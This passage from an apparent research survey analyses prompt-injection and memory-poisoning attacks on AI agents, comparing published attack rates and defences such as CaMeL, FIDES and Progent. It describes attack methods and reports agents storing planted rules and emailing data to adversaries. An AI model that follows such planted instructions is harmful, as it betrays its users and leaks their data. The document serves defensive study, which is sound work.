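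The survey calls this literature sparse and gives no success rates for the four studies, so it doesn't show how easily such attacks spread in practice. It recommends that future tests measure how many robots an attack reaches and how many steps it travels. It also recommends that a robot check who made a claim, whether the source has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A second robot can sometimes go and look for that evidence, which gives robots an advantage over office agents.

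### Memory as a channel from the past

Stored memory carries messages from an agent's earlier sessions to its later ones. An adversary who plants an entry today doesn't need to be present when the agent uses it next month. Under the lowest-label rule, a note the agent wrote while reading a stranger's email should keep the email's label. But according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), current systems have no robust way to track where entries came from.

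They describe four ways in which outside content gets into memory:

- The content tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The agent has standing instructions to save whatever seems useful, and the content seems useful.
- The agent condenses a long session into a summary, which mixes what the user said with what strangers wrote.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an adversary added.

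The last of these can get worse with time, because some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Later steps may then depend on the harmful step.

A planted entry does harm only if the system stores it, a later session retrieves it and the agent acts on it. Writing $S$, $R$ and $A$ for these three events,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S) \times P(R \mid S) \times P(A \mid S, R).$$

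A published rate can go into this formula only if its denominator matches. Studies also define the same terms differently. Dash and colleagues use "attack success" to mean only that the agent stored the entry, and "retrieval success" to mean that a stored entry influenced a later session, which combines the second and third stages.

The tests used two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over the types of attack, OpenClaw stored 34.25% of the planted entries, and 17.40% of the stored entries affected a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. The second rate counts only stored entries from the same trials, so multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives the share of planted entries that were stored and then affected a later session. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

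Hermes and OpenClaw ran the same model, so the eightfold gap comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and condenses its memory more often. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a stranger's text can end up in the highest-ranked part of the prompt. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

### The 98% and the 60%

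Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, used emails and calendar invitations to attack office assistants with five different memory designs and four small or mid-sized models. They report storage rates of about 98% and activation rates of about 60%. In one of their 16 scenarios, an email falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed, but gives the assistant no orders. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to email that colleague, the message goes to the adversary.

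It is tempting to multiply 98% by 60% and report that 59% of attacks succeed. Whether that is right depends on what the 60% is a share of:

- If it is a share of all attempts, the overall success rate is simply 60%.
- If it is a share of stored entries, the overall rate is about 59%.
- If it is a share of retrieved entries, the retrieval rate has to go into the product too.

The reported average retrieval rate of around 94% covers only two of the four models. Applying it to all four would give an estimate of roughly 55%, which is probably too high because retrieval fell as low as 57% for some combinations of memory design and model.

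Torres and colleagues describe activation as measured after retrieval, which suggests that the activation rate is a share of retrieved entries only. But they also attribute a comparison attack's low activation rates to low retrieval, which makes sense only if entries that the assistant never retrieved count as failures. They publish no formula that would show which calculation they used. The retrieval and activation rates are best reported separately.

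Activation also varied with how an assistant uses its memories. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples, had the lowest activation rates for false facts, at 28–63%. However, an ordinary planted command from an older benchmark activated 92% of the time against ExpeL, though it failed almost every time against most of the others.

### Stages measured separately

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, did define each denominator. They hid text in documents to make assistants store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain server. They then tested retrieval and use in new sessions. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, and later requests on a related topic, the results across six models were:

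| Stage | Lowest | Highest | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by the model itself | 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 97.0% (GPT-5.4) | Attempts |
| Retrieved | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 98% (GPT-5.4) | Stored memories |
| Acted on | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Sessions with the memory retrieved |

The models differed far more in what they stored than in what they did afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored these memories, but it acted on them more than half the time when they were in its context. Retrieval fell to 13–18% when later requests were on unrelated topics. An adversary therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, though a topic like sending email is easy to guess.

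Multiplying the stage rates can overstate the end-to-end rate, even when the denominators are clear. For GPT-5.4 the product is $0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.83 \approx 79\%$, but the highest end-to-end rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model on these tasks is 66%. They tested the later stages separately from the first so that models that rarely store anything would still have enough trials. At least one stage must have succeeded less often in the end-to-end runs than in the separate tests.

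A stage may also look safe because the test never reached it. Leong put a document containing a false forwarding rule into the collection that an agent searches. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a status email. Of 29 model versions tested in October 2026, seven sent an email to the adversary's address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs.

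GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never included the adversary in an email in 40 runs each, although they had stored the adversary's address in most of those runs. They had sent almost no email to anybody, because the user had only asked for a draft, so these runs don't show that the models remember a bad rule but decline to follow it. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, they included the adversary in 20 of 20, 5 of 20 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

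The wording of the agent's own note seems to have mattered. In this last test, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the adversary in 11 of the 17 runs where the agent had saved a plain forwarding rule to memory. They did so in none of the other 23 runs, where the agent had written a warning, a reminder to verify the rule, or nothing that named the address. This is a correlation in a small test, but it suggests that agents should save any doubts about a claim along with the claim itself.

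Counting how often an agent saves something would not have revealed this, because three other versions called the save tool in most runs but never stored the adversary's address. Several Claude models stored the address only inside a security warning.

### Memory that a team shares

All four memory studies tested agents with their own memory and leave the problems of a team's shared memory mostly open. For example, one agent may store a rule that it would never follow itself, and a less careful agent may then read the rule and act on it. Leong points out this possibility but does not demonstrate it. Dash and colleagues exclude memory shared by several users from their study.

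Shared memory also makes cleanup harder. Deleting the stranger's claim about the bearing doesn't delete the list of faults that the maintenance agent based on it, or the plan that the next agent based on the list. To find these, the team needs a record of which entries each new entry drew on, which the lowest-label rule also requires.

Agents may also still have access to the document that planted the memory. In another of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.1 could store the forwarding rule but lost the tool for recalling it before the final session. It still emailed the adversary in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the document collection again. When it lost document search as well, it emailed the adversary in none of 285 runs. Leong ran these tests before fixing a fault in the memory tool, so the count of 74 may be inaccurate. Still, a team that erases a planted memory but leaves its source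 in place will probably learn the same thing again.

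## What measured attack rates show about channels

The control-room and memory experiments used different models, attackers and tests of success, so comparing their rates can't show whether a forged order is more dangerous than a planted memory. One developer does test the same model in several settings and publishes a rate for each. Those rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but differences between channels probably don't explain much of the gap.

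### One model in three settings

Anthropic tests Claude Fable 5.1 in three settings, which it calls surfaces. These are coding, computer use (where the agent views a screen and uses the mouse and keyboard) and web browsing. In each test, the agent comes across a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The rates below are for the model with extended thinking and without injection probes, which are safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

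| Surface | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Professional testers | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

At face value, a planted instruction is about 130 times as likely to work on a coding agent as on one that operates a screen.

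The automated attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The browser attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models. Attacks written for Fable 5.1 would probably have succeeded more often.

Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately favoring the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and 200 tries would give the victim many chances to notice.

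### The older model behind the coding rate

Fable 5.1 didn't answer most of the coding requests. When a request sets off Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, an older model answers in its place. In the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate is a weighted average of the two:

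$$0.95 \times 9.77\% + 0.05 \times 0\% \approx 9.3\%.$$

So it is almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because zero successes in 369 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and those requests weren't a random sample. The classifier diverts requests that look like hacking, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have differed from the ones that succeeded against Opus 4.8. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the diverted requests on Fable 5.1 too.

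The fallback also affected the browser test. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and Opus 5 in another 5%, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 remained in use. In computer use, only 10% of requests fell back, and one of the two successful attacks came through the older model.

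The comparison is cleaner for Claude Sonnet 5, because none of its coding requests fell back. With thinking on, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of coding attempts, 2.25% of computer-use attempts and 0.28% of browser attempts. Computer use was therefore its weak surface and coding was fairly safe, the opposite of what Fable 5.1's rates suggest.

The 9.26% still matters to anyone who deploys Fable 5.1 as Anthropic sells it, since their agent will fall back to another model in the same way. A safeguard against misuse by users can evidently make an agent easier for outsiders to manipulate if the replacement model is easier to fool. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

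### What a stronger attacker changes

Gray Swan trained a second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each.

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
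| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5's rate went from second-lowest to highest, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Its original rate of 2.68% reflected the attacker's limits at least as much as the model's strength.

The effect is even clearer for Opus 4.8. In the new test, it answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and accounted for all the successful attacks, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks it faced succeeded. The earlier attacker succeeded 9.77% of the time. On a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan, where Opus 4.8 also answered in place of Fable 5.1, the attack succeeded in only one of 1,653 runs (0.06%). The mix of tasks wasn't identical, but a difference this large must come largely from the attackers.

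Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the stronger test, and no attack succeeded. This is better evidence of resistance than the earlier 369 requests, though the classifier again determined which requests reached the model.

Anthropic reports the stronger attacker's results only for coding, which is one reason coding may now look like the most dangerous surface. An equally well-trained attacker might raise the computer-use rate just as sharply.

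The failure rate also depends on whether the model uses thinking. Against the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without. Gray Swan also found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, so comparisons with those cards can mislead.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting instructions injected by third parties and refusing users' malicious requests are separate abilities, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

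### The same attacks for every model

A shared benchmark removes some of these problems by giving every model the same attacks. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark grew out of public competitions in which people tried to manipulate leading models. The version Anthropic reports has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The adversary's goals include stealing data, destroying it, taking over a system and making unauthorised payments.

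| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of those models fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

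Fable 5.1 therefore seems clearly more robust than Astra against these attacks, but the two companies tested under different conditions. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic left out its injection probes but kept the classifiers that trigger fallbacks to older models, which answered 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The fallbacks made little difference here, because attacks succeeded about as rarely on the fallback model as on Fable 5.1.

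The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, from an earlier edition. The rate was 4.8% in September, but Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started to include fallbacks, so the increase doesn't mean that the model got worse.

On the benchmark, Fable 5.1's attack success rates after 15 attempts were 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. In the Shade tests, by contrast, coding was far more vulnerable than computer use. In February 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also more vulnerable in computer use than in coding. VentureBeat reports that no attack in 200 attempts succeeded in coding, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against an agent that operated a screen.

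Neither the Shade results nor the benchmark gives a stable ranking of which surfaces are most vulnerable. A reader would protect coding agents first based on the Shade results alone, but would start with agents that use a screen based on the benchmark alone.

### From one attempt to two hundred

Adversaries can often try again, so a deployer would like to convert the rate for one attempt into a rate for many. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

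$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Anthropic's tables list both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which makes a check possible.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Predicted scenarios broken | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 |
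| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 200 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row but the last. The match in that row is weak support for the formula, because Fable 5.1's computer-use rate comes from two successes in 2,800 attempts, and two successes can break only one or two scenarios.

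The likely reason for the misses is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Let $p_i$ be the probability of success per attempt in scenario $i$, and $\bar{p}$ the average over $n$ scenarios. The expected share of scenarios broken is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

The inequality holds because extra successes in an already broken scenario raise the average rate without adding to the number of broken scenarios. For example, all five of Opus 5's successes in computer use were in the same scenario.

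A simple model reproduces the coding result with probes. Suppose 22 of the 40 scenarios are immune and attacks on each of the other 18 succeed 4.6% of the time. The average success rate is still about 2.05%, but 200 attempts per scenario will almost certainly produce at least one success in each of the 18 vulnerable scenarios. The real difficulties surely vary more smoothly than this, but outsiders can't work out how without the number of successes in each scenario.

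Similar attempts would have much the same effect. If Shade tries 200 variations on one idea and the model detects it, the later attempts add little to the chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts, since later attempts would be stronger.

Other published attack rates are also lower than the formula predicts. Against Opus 4.6, a 17.8% success rate for one attempt implies near-certain success by the 200th, but VentureBeat gives 78.6%. In the coding test that Narisetty and colleagues cite, 4.7% per attempt implies 99% after a hundred attempts, but the measured rate was 63.0%. The gap is smaller with only 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 5's 0.4% per attempt implies about 6% and the reported rate is 4.8%.

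The formula gives an upper limit when scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker doesn't improve. This shouldn't reassure a deployer much, because they don't know whether their agent resembles the immune scenarios or the vulnerable ones. The average attack rate understates the danger to a vulnerable agent.

Results with no successful attacks also need careful interpretation. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions, no browser attack worked on Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, up to about 3% of the rest could still be vulnerable. The share could be higher, because the scenarios weren't a random sample and the attackers had not adapted to auto mode.

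### Direct and indirect attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's internal tests come closer to comparing two channels, because they separate attacks in the user's turn from attacks in outside content. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its models resist. Subtracting from 100% gives these failure rates:

| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.05% | 3.77% |
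| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

The direct rate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an August update to its system card, as described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI doesn't name the model for the earlier indirect figure, but it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

Both models resisted direct attacks better than attacks through tool output. This is odd if the instruction hierarchy is what protects them, because the hierarchy ranks tool output below the user.

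The two tests pose different problems, though. In a direct attack, the user tries to override a system or developer instruction, so the model has an explicit rule to uphold. An indirect attack is meant to redirect an agent mid-task, often toward an action that no rule forbids. The second problem may be harder for reasons unrelated to how much the model trusts each source.

OpenAI also produced these attacks with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and used the same approach to train Astra. The Gray Swan benchmark is a harder test because its attacks come from outside OpenAI. Attacks on Astra there succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, which implies an average of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate for indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal tests. The units aren't quite the same, because OpenAI averages its internal rate over queries to the model.

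Another OpenAI test covers messages from other agents. An agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 52% on the message-board test and its 3.77% for indirect attacks may come from how the tests were designed, rather than from the model trusting other agents far more than web pages. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke the behaviour it measured, and the test had its own task, goals and scoring.

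### Surfaces and channels

Even a perfect comparison of surfaces would not compare channels. A surface is the software an agent works in. A stranger's email can reach an agent through a mail tool, a browser tab or a screenshot of a mail program, but all three surfaces carry the same channel because the writer and purpose are the same. Conversely, a coding agent may read several channels on one surface, such as its employer's instructions, a stranger's bug report and a downloaded manual.

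Surfaces also differ in what an agent can do. An agent with a command line can delete files or send data away in one step, while an agent that works a mouse may need a dozen clicks, any of which can go wrong. A low attack rate in computer use could therefore partly reflect agents trying to follow the injected instructions and failing. NeuralTrust points to a similar split in OpenAI's older tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on function calling and a perfect 1.000 on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since retired both because recent models do too well on them.

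Developers' rates are still useful for deciding which product to buy or which safeguard to switch on, but a plant's managers can't use them to determine whether the maintenance manual needs more protection than the mailbox.

### Moving one false order between channels

An experiment could answer that question by keeping everything fixed except the channel. Suppose researchers build 100 scenarios in which a team runs the simulated plant, and write a false order to stop the cooling pump for each. They run every scenario several times with the order in an email, several times with it in the manual and several times with it in a message from another agent. The model, the tools, the state of the plant and the test of success stay the same. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of runs in scenario $i$ in which the order works through channel $c$, the effect of using the manual instead of email is

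$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{i,\text{manual}} - p_{i,\text{email}}\right).$$

Each scenario appears on both sides of the subtraction, so a mixture of easy and hard ones can't create a difference by itself.

The researchers would need to record whether the team read the order, because a team that never opened the manual hasn't resisted it. They should also place the order at about the same point in the prompt each time, since the position of text can affect how a model treats it.

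Wording is harder to hold fixed. A sentence that looks normal in an email may look strange in a manual, so identical text would put attacks through some channels at a disadvantage. If researchers rewrite the injected instruction to suit each channel, they may do it better for some channels than for others. It would be best to run both versions, one with identical text and one in which the same automated attacker adapts the text to each channel with the same number of tries. Comparing the results would show how much of a channel's danger comes from what an attacker can make look natural there.

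A third set of runs could replace the order with a false temperature reading that makes stopping the pump seem correct. This would separate how readily the team obeys orders from the channel from how readily it believes the channel's reports. Runs with no attack would show how often the team stops the pump by mistake, and runs with genuine orders would show whether the team resists attacks only by ignoring everyone.

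The experiment would need about 680 independent runs per channel to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 15% one at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Repeated runs of one scenario provide less information than independent runs, as the coding results suggest, so adding scenarios helps more than adding attempts.

If identical text worked equally well in every channel, the team would be responding to the wording, and the deployer's ranking of channels would have no effect. The results of Ye and colleagues on style and role markers make this quite plausible. If the text worked far more often in the manual page than in the email, the team would be distinguishing between channels, and an adversary could exploit that by getting text into the manual.

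How often an attacker can write to each channel would need a separate estimate. Anthropic notes that an adversary can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The same adversary might get only one chance to alter a manual. If an email works 0.1% of the time and an altered manual page works 50% of the time, a thousand emails produce an average of one success and a single manual page produces an average of 0.5. The email successes may also come all at once, since a message that works on one agent will probably work on others running the same model.

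Several existing studies have parts of this design. Schmotz and colleagues moved instructions from a skill's text into a script and found that location had a real effect. But whoever writes the skill controls both the text and the script, so the effect concerns how agents use a file, not whom they trust. Lupinacci and colleagues varied the route, but they also changed the wording and the receiving agent's job. NRT-Bench pools its four channels.

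Researchers may already be able to use LivePI to compare attack success across email, local documents and public web posts, if they include only attacks with the same technique and goal. That would still leave out messages between agents, where the false order would come from another agent on the team.

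## Which defences fit which channels

Nobody has yet measured attack rates for each channel, but deployers still have to decide how to protect each one. One way to choose a defence is to identify which property of trust an attack exploits, and then change that property.

| Property changed | Examples | Attacks it stops | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Locked document store, logs without outsiders' text | Outsiders planting content | Anything the remaining writers do, including mistakes |
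| Authentication | Logins, signatures, a separate key for each agent | Impersonation, and changes made after signing | Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders, authentic but false readings |
| Authority | Fixed plans, labels checked before an action, lists of permitted actions | Planted orders | False facts that lead the team to misuse a permitted action |
| Evidential weight | Marking claims as unverified, requiring a second source | A false claim from one source | Sources that the adversary can falsify together |

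Restricting write access works well for a manual, which few people need to change, but not for a public mailbox, which has to accept messages from strangers. Authentication suits channels where the sender's identity matters, such as those carrying managers' orders. It protects a gauge much less, because a wrong reading can still have a valid signature.

Most recent research on defences uses software outside the model to limit what an agent is authorised to do. The best-known designs separate control (which actions the agent takes) from data (the values used in those actions).

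### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, divides an agent between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but never the tools' output. It writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a separate interpreter runs it. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content but can't use tools.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. A command planted in the email can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it can make the quarantined model return the adversary's address. Willison proposed the two-model split in 2023 and credits the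 CaMeL researchers with finding this flaw.

CaMeL deals with the flaw by labelling values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter records each value's sources, who may read it, and which other values it depends on. Before each tool call, a policy written by the deployer allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. Bob's address came from an email, so the policy can block the reminder or prompt the user, unless the address is on a trusted list.

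These policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about a whole plan, such as requiring an incident team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT adds a check that traces every possible path through the plan before any tool runs. It simplifies loops to make this feasible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

CaMeL's drawbacks look modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which it completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of those tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing data. CaMeL's usefulness fell severely on their own benchmark of 60 tasks, which all require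 such a change and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's restricted language also doesn't let agents define their own functions.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model choose one action at a time, as ordinary agents do. FIDES controls what enters the model's prompt. It labels messages, tool calls, their arguments and individual fields of a tool's output, so an email's timestamp can be trusted even when its text is not. Each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Trust labels follow the lowest-label rule, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Only people who could read all the inputs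 may read the result.

If a tool's output would lower the label of the prompt, FIDES stores the output in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading what is in it. Before a consequential tool call, the software checks that

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted},$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to use the tool, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, and $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of two labels. The deployer can relax this for particular arguments. For example, a message might need a trusted recipient but be allowed to contain a summary of untrusted web pages.

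Sometimes the model has to learn something from untrusted data before it can continue. A quarantined model can then answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the label records the format. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer even from an untrusted source, which amounts to endorsement, because one bit is too small to hold a planted command. That is reasonable for planted commands but not for false facts, since an adversary could still cause a false answer to a question such as whether the pressure is too high.

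In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A deployer can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so real labels would be less accurate. The security also cost a lot of usefulness, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

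| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

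Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the prompt untrusted, which blocks the payment. A plant's agent team would have the same problem with its maintenance manual. The deployer would have to label the manual trusted, and the team's security would then depend on who can edit it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for such labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The tool labels files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private ones as trusted. That is practical, but if an employee copies a stranger's text into a private repository, the tool labels it as trusted.

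### What separating control from data leaves open

An adversary can do harm without changing the plan. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows the user's intended steps but sends a transfer to an account number the adversary supplied. CaMeL's policies can catch this if they require a trusted source for the account number.

Policies are harder to write when false data determines which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner has to prepare for many situations it can't see, so it writes branches such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An adversary who displays a fake notice can make the agent take that branch and click on the wrong thing. The researchers call this branch steering. A false pressure reading can likewise trigger a branch that opens a valve when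 the pressure passes a limit.

Foerster and colleagues propose cross-checks, such as comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code or asking a second model. They expect any such defence for screen agents to work only some of the time, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations. If the plan needs a critical value that no authorised source can supply, the agent asks the user for it while planning, before it has read anything that could influence the question.

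Tool descriptions are another gap. FIDES treats them as trusted, like the user's messages, so a malicious description can influence the planner directly.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a further problem that teams create. They built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted command. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the applicants' data to the adversary.

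Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were against GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off all policies on data, so the tests show protection against planted instructions but provide little evidence about protection against false values.

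On a different benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeLs lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. In some failures, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the orchestrator's fixed plan used that data without detecting the substitution.

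### Testing an outside defence against an adaptive attack

Most tests of these defences use attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, tested one defence, Progent, against an attacker who knew about it. In Progent, a model writes the rules about which tool calls to allow and can update them as the agent works.

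The researchers paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attack goal available in that setting. Qwen2.5-7B served as both the agent and the rule writer. They ran the agent against a standard attack with no defence, then against the same attack with Progent, then with Progent against an adaptive attack aimed at the rule writer. They repeated the study three times.

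| Setting | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

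Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth. In banking, it did this without reducing the number of completed tasks. In office work, no attacks had succeeded even without Progent, but adding it halved the number of completed tasks. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The adaptive result is weaker evidence than it looks. On Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because disguising the command for the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey it. A better attacker might avoid this problem. The results hardly changed between runs, but each run repeated the same few tasks, so other tasks might give different figures. The researchers also didn't test attacks that use only actions the rules already permit, and they name these attacks as the next thing to test.

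### One valve, four channels

Suppose the plant normally runs at 15.5 MPa and has a relief valve that releases coolant when the pressure gets too high. The team is allowed to open the valve only above 16.2 MPa. An adversary wants the team to open it at normal pressure, which would drain coolant that the reactor needs.

| How the request arrives | First check | If the adversary passes it |
|---|---|---|
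| A manager's message orders the team to open the valve | The login check stops an impostor | A stolen account passes, but the true pressure is below the limit, so the team refuses |
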